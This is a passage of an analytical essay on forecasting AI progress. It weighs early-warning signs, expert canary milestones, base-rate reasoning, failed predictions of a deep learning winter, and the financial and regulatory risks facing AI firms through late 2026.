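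Korzekwa acknowledges that he did not test the patterns statistically, and he put the chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong at about 50%. Most of his examples began as candidates for sudden jumps, so they are unrepresentative. Nuclear weapons are an exception to the first pattern, since the first ones were devastating. He thinks this is because scarce materials and wartime urgency forced the designers to solve the practical problems in advance. Computer chips are an exception to the pattern of faster progress, because they improved at a steady pace through several changes of technology.

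It is also unclear what counts as a first version. The steam engine's improvement appears quick or very slow depending on whether one starts from Thomas Savery's weak pump of 1698, Thomas Newcomen's mine engine of 1712 or the locomotives of the early 1800s. Anyone free to choose the starting point and the measure can find the pattern in almost any history.

It is also unclear which neural network counts as the crude first version. It might be Rosenblatt's perceptron, which came more than fifty years before the breakthrough of October 2012, or Google's expensive and inaccurate network of June 2012, which came four months before it. The run of smaller advances fits better, since networks were winning contests in recognizing handwriting and traffic signs from 2009 to 2011. Experts also disagreed about neural networks, but they disagree about most unsolved problems, so their disagreement would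 not have singled out neural networks.

### Improvement before anyone sells the product

In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015), Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee studied 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved a great deal before anyone produced them commercially. The gains came from research, through new materials, changes in how researchers made the devices, and smaller features. Economists often explain falling costs by production instead, since firms get better at making a product as they make more of it.

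If this happens often, sales figures are the wrong place to look for a coming technology, and laboratory records are the right one. A forecaster can also turn such records into a date:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(performance needed / performance now)

If a device performs at 1/32 of the level a product needs and its performance doubles every two years, it will be good enough after five doublings, or 10 years, and will have no sales until then.

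Neural networks had been on the market since the first cheque readers in 1996, so they do not strictly belong in Funk and Magee's category. But for photographs and conversational speech, they improved in laboratories for years before companies used them widely, and anyone could look up their error rates. However, the formula needs a threshold, and nobody had said how low an image classifier's error had to be before computer vision researchers would switch to neural networks. Funk and Magee also chose technologies that had already improved a great deal, so their study does not show how often laboratory progress fails to produce something people want to buy.

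### Canaries

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because bad air affected the birds before the miners. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, use the word for a milestone that makes many later advances possible. They propose finding canaries in three steps:

1. Ask experts from different fields what current methods cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone.
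2. Have the experts draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second.
3. Look for milestones with unusually many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks, which are the only way to reach something important.

The interviewers should ask people about what they know. A machine learning researcher has no special insight into the path to human-level AI, but does know how the methods they use every day fail. A psychologist can point out human abilities that machines lack.

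In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper, Cremer and Whittlestone report a partial trial. They wanted early warning of AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically useful work. Cremer interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or other computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience, and asked them, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do. The answers produced more than 30 milestones, including causal reasoning, common sense, grammar and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight).

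Flexible memory, one of the milestones on the map, is the ability to store knowledge and then find and update it in new situations. One arrow leads to it from compact representations, because a system cannot store every detail of what it perceives. Five arrows lead from it to reinterpreting old data, learning from changing data, learning continually, drawing analogies, and acting where rewards come long after the action. This made it a candidate canary. Symbol-like representations, shown on the map as a basis for grammar and mathematical reasoning, were another. The 2021 article adds a third, the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as intentions.

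The trial does not test the method properly, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves instead of having experts draw it. They call the results preliminary and acknowledge that experts may not agree on a single map and that machine learning researchers may overrate their own topics. They also warn that a good map could speed up the progress it is meant to warn of. They would set a low bar for naming canaries because they consider a missed warning worse than a false one. That is reasonable for a government deciding what to monitor, but it would produce more false alarms.

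Vague milestones are also hard to use as early warnings. Language models now write grammatical text and solve hard mathematical problems, yet nobody announced beforehand that the milestone of symbol-like representations had been reached. The models may have learned something similar internally, but outsiders saw what the models could do before they saw evidence of such representations.

Someone could have tried this method in 2009, since Bart Kosko had in 1986 described the type of map used in the trial. The result would have depended on who took part. Most vision researchers believed in careful design and would probably have put better features at the centre. Hinton and his collaborators would have drawn the right map, with the training of deep networks at the centre and arrows to speech, handwriting and photographs.

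### Etzioni's list

Cremer and Whittlestone took the idea of canaries from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. In February 2020 he published *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* in MIT Technology Review. He wanted canaries to be signs that would appear before human-level AI, so he ruled out the full Turing test, which a machine could pass only after reaching that level. His canaries were AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test.

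AI systems have since passed the limited Turing tests. One of Etzioni's examples was the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. He told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because "it" was too large, and Alexa could not say what to do. Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several language models scored above 90% on such sentences by 2019, the year before his article. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put human accuracy at about 92%. Alexa, a commercial product, was well behind the research. Etzioni's other example, a substantive conversation on a rich topic, has been routine for chatbots since about 2023.

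The other three are partly met. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, but only in certain areas. In 2025 Google researchers reported that their chatbot AMIE diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately than primary-care doctors did. The consultations were all typed, which leaves out much of a doctor's job. AI agents can now design and run machine learning experiments, but people still choose most of the goals.

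Etzioni expected "ample time" between the first fallen canary and human-level AI. The LessWrong reply accepts most of his canaries but objects that if they mean human-level AI is close, little time will be left to prepare. The objection is strongest for AI doctors and self-driving cars. Both are finished applications that need many abilities at once, as well as safety testing and regulators' permission, so they may arrive after the research that made them possible. Cremer and Whittlestone's milestones should come earlier, which makes them much harder to recognise than Etzioni's.

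### Indicators from 2025 and 2026

Newer lists pay more attention to what happens inside AI companies. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra wants early warning of a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

Cotra considers ordinary benchmarks poor early warnings because their tasks are tidier than real work, they stop being useful once systems score close to the maximum, and companies decide when to publish results. A company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best model secret and release products only slightly better than theirs. The table lists her alternatives, with an assessment of whether each would come before or after the change.

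| Indicator | Warning or confirmation? |
|---|---|
| A company's best internal benchmark scores, published every few months | Warning, but high scores may not carry over to real work |
| Share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews | Confirms automation inside the company, warns people outside it |
| How much decision-making companies hand over to AI | Mostly confirmation, since companies would usually wait until AI had proved reliable |
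| Randomised trials of AI's effect on productivity | Confirmation |
| Expert forecasts that someone later checks | Warning, if the forecasters prove accurate |

The code measure is stricter than the amount of code AI writes, which company leaders like to quote. If people still have to read and approve every change, they limit the pace until AI does the reviewing too.

Randomised trials give the best evidence of cause, but they are slow, and companies may have replaced the tools by the time the results are out. The results so far also conflict. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers, while a later trial suggested a speedup but had problems with its method.

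For forecasts, Cotra favours the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, who predict what will happen in six months, a year and five years. The questions include whether companies will say that AI has slowed their hiring, and whether AI will be able to plan a real event. The six-month questions matter most at first, because their results soon show which forecasters have good judgment.

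All but the trials and the panel depend on companies releasing figures they may prefer to keep private. A third party could combine the figures and publish an industry total, but Cotra points out that with so few leading companies, people would guess who was behind it. A government agency could collect the figures in confidence, as central banks do with financial data. She doubts that a small agency could interpret them quickly or convince the public in time, and compares this to a pandemic in which only governments can see the infection data. In 2011, by contrast, anyone could read the error rates of Microsoft's speech networks in a conference paper.

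## Do the signs hold up against failed booms and the years since 2012?

Researchers found most of the proposed early signs by looking back at technologies that succeeded. This shows what share of successes had a given sign beforehand, but a forecaster needs to know what share of technologies with that sign go on to succeed, which is usually much lower.

Suppose 10% of research fields take off within five years. A certain sign appears beforehand in 80% of the fields that take off and in 20% of the others. For 1,000 fields, that gives:

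| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field takes off | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Field does not take off | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The sign appears in 260 fields, and 80 of them, or about 31%, take off. The selection problem is that someone who studied only the 100 successes would find the sign in 80 of them and might expect 80% of fields with the sign to take off. The sign is still useful, because a field with it has a 31% chance of taking off, compared with 10% for all fields and 2.7% (20 in 740) for fields without it.

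The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (share of successes with the sign / share of failures with the sign)

Here the odds are 1/9 × 80/20 = 4/9, or four take-offs for every nine failures. A history of successes can supply only the 80% figure. It would look the same if the sign also appeared in 80% of the failures, which would make the sign worthless, or in only 5% of them, which would make it right 64% of the time.

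A second, independent sign as good as the first would also raise the figure from 31% to 64%. But money, publications and enthusiasm tend to rise together when a field becomes fashionable, so seeing all three may be hardly better than seeing one. The result also depends on how rare take-offs are. If only 2% of fields take off, the sign in the example is right 7.5% of the time.

To count false alarms properly, a researcher has to start from a list of fields chosen without regard to their outcomes. Klavans and his colleagues did this when they scored thousands of research communities. Their figures for computing in 2014 imply that the score flagged about 65% of the communities that went on to grow exceptionally and about 5% of the rest. That ratio of 13 is much better than the 4 in the example, but the score predicted growth in the number of papers rather than better results.

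### Scoring six signs

No comparable list exists for the signs proposed for AI, but they can be checked against a few booms that ended differently. The scores below are judgements made with hindsight.

| Sign | Expert systems, 1984 | Neural networks, 1988 | Deep learning, 2011 | Relational databases, about 1980 | Internet, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Strong | Unclear | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
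| Publications and press | Strong | Strong | Weak | Unclear | Strong |
| Expert enthusiasm | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Strong |
| Cheaper inputs | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Wins on unrelated tasks | Weak | Weak | Strong | Unclear | Strong |
| Error falling with scale | Absent | Absent | Mixed | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Did the technology take off in the next five years? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

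Publicity was strong before both failures. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a founder of an expert-system company who remembered new companies forming at what seemed like one a week. By the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common in print as "artificial intelligence". In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, recalls similar excitement about neural networks. In 1986, a two-volume collection that Hinton helped put together sold out its first printing within weeks. The New York Times put neural networks on the front page of its science section, and a neuroscientist explained them on breakfast television.

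Deep learning had little money or publicity before it took off, and in 2011 it would have ranked far down a list of fields by either measure. The internet had plenty of both in 1999, so their presence does not rule out success. In these five cases, money and publicity hardly help to tell the successes from the failures.

Falling input prices are a better sign if the forecaster picks the right input. In the 1980s computers were getting cheaper, but the specialists who maintained expert systems were getting more expensive. Neural network researchers in 1988 could buy cheaper computers but not much faster ones, while researchers in 2011 had graphics cards and ImageNet.

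Wins on unrelated tasks separate deep learning from the failed booms most clearly, but this depends on how the wins are judged. By 1984, expert systems had worked out the structure of chemical compounds, diagnosed blood infections, helped geologists and configured computers. An enthusiast then could have rated this sign "strong", which would have been a false alarm. The table rates it "weak" because hardly anyone had compared these systems with the best alternative on a shared test, as the organisers of the traffic sign contest did in 2011.

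Relational databases are a reason not to read too much into the table. They looked much like expert systems from the outside, but Haigh points to a difference in whether customers could learn to use the product well, and none of the six signs measures that.

Two failures are also far too few to estimate how often a sign gives a false alarm. A sign that appears in half of all failed fields would still be missing from both of two randomly chosen failures a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that a sign appears in less than 20% of failures, a researcher would need to check 14 failed fields and find it in none.

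### Forecasts that deep learning would stall

Several people have predicted since 2012 that deep learning was about to stall, and their predictions can be checked without choosing successes in advance.

Filip Piekniewski, who worked on computer vision, argued in *AI winter is well on its way* (May 2018) that the decline had already begun, though it was not yet obvious. He gave three main kinds of evidence. Prominent researchers had become quieter. Andrew Ng, for example, had gone from 0.80 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018. Image recognition had stopped improving much with more computing, so in his view deep learning did not scale. Self-driving cars were failing. One of Uber's had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Nvidia's test car could not go ten miles without a human taking over.

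Piekniewski was "fairly positive" that a winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but he gave no date and said he had no idea how deep it would be. In his *AI winter* update that October, he reported that the post had received nearly a quarter of a million views, and he took its popularity as almost proof that something was going on.

No winter had come by November 2026, eight and a half years later. By his own figures, Ng's rate of tweeting had also halved between 2014 and 2015 and then more than doubled, so a drop in tweets was an unreliable sign. ImageNet scores had levelled off partly because the winning error was already down to 2.25% in 2017, which left little room for improvement.

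Piekniewski argued that more computing was of little use without far more examples, and his most interesting mistake was to think that in practice only simulated games could supply them. That was reasonable for labelled photographs, but text on the web also supplied examples, and nobody had to label it. OpenAI released its first GPT model the following month.

He was right about cars in the short term. Tesla's promised coast-to-coast drive without human help had not happened, and driverless taxis took years longer to spread than their makers had predicted. But he wrongly treated the hardest application as a measure of the whole field.

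Marcus had been predicting limits for even longer. In an early 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. He gave a more detailed argument in a March 2022 essay in Nautilus, writing that OpenAI's scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that they were observations that might stop holding, like the trend in computer chips. He added that research on models larger than GPT-3 had found gains faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, so the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

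One of Marcus's examples was a prompt in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Another example was a late 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon every time. A program with hand-written rules beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. Marcus concluded that reliable AI would probably need to combine neural networks with symbols.

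In November 2024 the press reported, citing people inside the companies, that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller improvements than they had hoped from making models larger. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was reportedly a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been. An interviewer for Communications of the ACM remarked to Marcus that several people in the field now seemed to agree about diminishing returns, and Marcus traced the phrase to his 2022 essay.

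### What happened to measured capability?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for some models released since Marcus's essay.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
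| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

In the 13 months after GPT-4, the best score rose by only about 1.5 points, which an observer in April 2024 could have cited as evidence of a stall. It then rose by nearly 27 points in the next 19 months. Epoch AI puts the average pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

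The change came at roughly the same time as reasoning models. These are language models that developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, largely by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, two months before the reports of diminishing returns.

Orion was released as GPT-4.5, and its score fits those reports well. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but it scored five points below o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores do not overlap. A later analysis by Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Some of that gap arose because companies put their effort into reasoning models, so the older approach could probably have gained more than 6 points a year.

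The reports were therefore largely right about making models bigger but misleading about the pace of AI. Marcus's 2022 claim about scaling holds up in the same limited way. His broader claim that deep learning was near a wall does not hold up, because reasoning models are still neural networks and improved faster than their predecessors. The critics overlooked the new method in 2024, much as most computer vision researchers had overlooked neural networks before 2012.

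Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures of capability by fitting different curves to part of the data and checking how well they predicted the rest. Three of the four showed strong evidence of a faster pace. One of these was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. Its growth sped up by about 40% in October 2024. But the measures are not fully independent, since they rely heavily on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and reasoning models do best. The slow year after GPT-4 is also uncertain, because GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 115 to 133.

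The newest evidence is harder to check. The website Globaia reports that METR assessed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimated in November 2026 that progress there had about doubled. METR reportedly warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

### Where the critics were right

Marcus's point about reliability has held up better than his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. He argued that deep learning works best when rough results are good enough. Nobody is hurt if a phone mislabels a photograph of a rabbit, but a radiologist's mistake can kill a patient. Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus wrote in Nautilus in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

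The problem has persisted as models have improved. METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimates were about 12 hours at 50% and an hour and ten minutes at 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% figure is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without checking it. Even 80% is low for this purpose, because a job made up of five such tasks that must all succeed would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

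The critics also have a good point about economic returns. *Could the AI bubble burst?* (2026), an opinion column in The Indian Express, cites an MIT report in which 95% of organisations saw no return on their AI projects, despite $30–40 billion of investment. The report dates from 2025, so it provides little evidence about newer models. The trials of programmers' productivity that Mogensen and Stockton discuss have given conflicting results. A model can score much higher on benchmarks without making its users much more productive, particularly if they have to check everything it does.

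### Is another winter coming?

The best argument against a new winter is that AI companies earn far more revenue than expert systems ever did. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) adds that about 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. By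 contrast, the 1984 panel could name very few expert systems with proven savings.

But companies can pay for a product without profiting from it. Many bought expert-system software in the 1980s and gave it up only when they found out what it cost to maintain. Most of Anthropic's large customers are too new for us to know whether they will stay.

Growth was also slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), an increase of 145%. It then rose 47% to $17.0 billion in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year, so the slowdown is hardly a sign of collapse.

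The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of that was a change in the value of its financing agreements, mainly because notes that investors could convert into shares became more valuable. Its operating loss, which excludes such changes, was $1.3 billion.

The commitments are a bigger risk. A News reports that Anthropic's contracts for computing and infrastructure total about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion was due within a year. That total is about 11 years of revenue at the end-of-October rate of $81 billion a year. The company can probably afford this if growth continues for another two or three years, but it can't if customers stop increasing their spending.

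The same is true of the industry. Kiplinger's *Why Anthropic’s Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check* (2026) cites an estimate by The Economist that AI needs about $3 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn a normal return. That is 37 times Anthropic's October figure. If companies build less than planned, they will also need less revenue.

Some of the demand comes from within the industry. Chip makers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on chips and cloud services. Almost 29% of the value of investment deals involving AI companies went to other companies in the same industry, according to a Bank for International Settlements figure that the Greek site Newsbomb cites in its summary of a Financial Times analysis. Such investment can make demand look stronger than it is and spread losses quickly if one large company gets into trouble.

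Professional opinion is divided, partly along lines of financial interest. iDNES.cz's *Nadšení z AI střídají obavy*, a Czech article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes fund managers at Pimco and Bain Capital who expected a fall, and heads of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley who were more optimistic. Morgan Stanley's chief thought total spending on AI could reach $10–15 trillion. Both banks were lead underwriters of Anthropic's share sale, so they had a direct interest in the boom continuing. Some sceptics have a financial interest too, such as the investor Michael Burry, who says real demand for AI is tiny and has bet against Nvidia.

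Share prices were not a clear sign either way. Anthropic's shares, which it sold at $83, rose more than 30% on their first day but fell back to about $87 within a week.

### A bust, a halt or a pause

People who argue about a new winter often mean different events. Investors could lose a lot of money while the technology keeps improving. Research could stop producing better systems while money is still plentiful. Or governments and companies could deliberately slow down work that is going well.

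Financial busts can happen without a technical failure. According to The Indian Express, investment in railways reached 6.7% of national income during the British railway boom of the 1840s. Investors lost heavily in the crash, but 90% of the infrastructure stayed in use. After the internet bubble burst in March 2000, the Nasdaq share index fell by 78%, and more than half of the listed internet companies had failed by 2004. The fibre-optic cables laid during the boom stayed in the ground and made internet access cheaper.

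A bust would leave less for later AI work. Buildings and power connections last for decades, but chips quickly become outdated. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a chip bought six years ago provides an eighth as much per dollar as one bought today.

A bust would probably slow research too, because growth in training compute has depended mostly on higher spending. If spending stopped rising and only chip performance improved, doubling every two years, training compute for the largest language models would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of about fivefold. Progress would still be steady, but much slower unless better methods made up the difference.

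A crash would also do damage well beyond AI companies. HotNews.ro's *O prăbușire este absolut posibilă* ("A crash is absolutely possible"), which summarises The Economist, says the ten largest stocks with high exposure to AI make up almost 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Large losses in those stocks could make governments and universities more cautious about AI research, even if the research were going well.

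The evidence for a halt in research is the weakest of the three. Progress on the capability measures sped up in 2024, and Epoch AI has found no slowdown since, at least on the index. Progress could still stop on tasks where answers are hard to check, because current training methods need a way to recognise a right answer. The benchmarks would be slow to show such a halt.

By late 2026 a deliberate slowdown had become a serious possibility. On 5 November, two days after the Democrats won control of Congress, the Nasdaq fell by 5.5%, its largest one-day drop in 19 months. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* (2026) reports that investors feared tighter rules would slow data centre construction. Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted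 a pause in AI development to be a first-day priority for the new House majority.

Such proposals are far from law, and some analysts expected a divided government to make sharp changes less likely. But AI companies were also talking about slowing down. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and to take as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe.

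A pause would not be an AI winter in the usual sense, because disappointment would not be the cause. The limits that Congress placed on ARPA in the 1970s were similar in that they cut AI funding for reasons unrelated to the field's results. The fall in share prices on 5 November is also poor evidence that the technology was failing, because investors were reacting to an election.

Outsiders could find it hard to tell a pause from a halt, because public benchmark scores would level off in both cases. People inside the companies would know whether larger training runs had stopped producing better models (a halt) or nobody was starting them (a pause).
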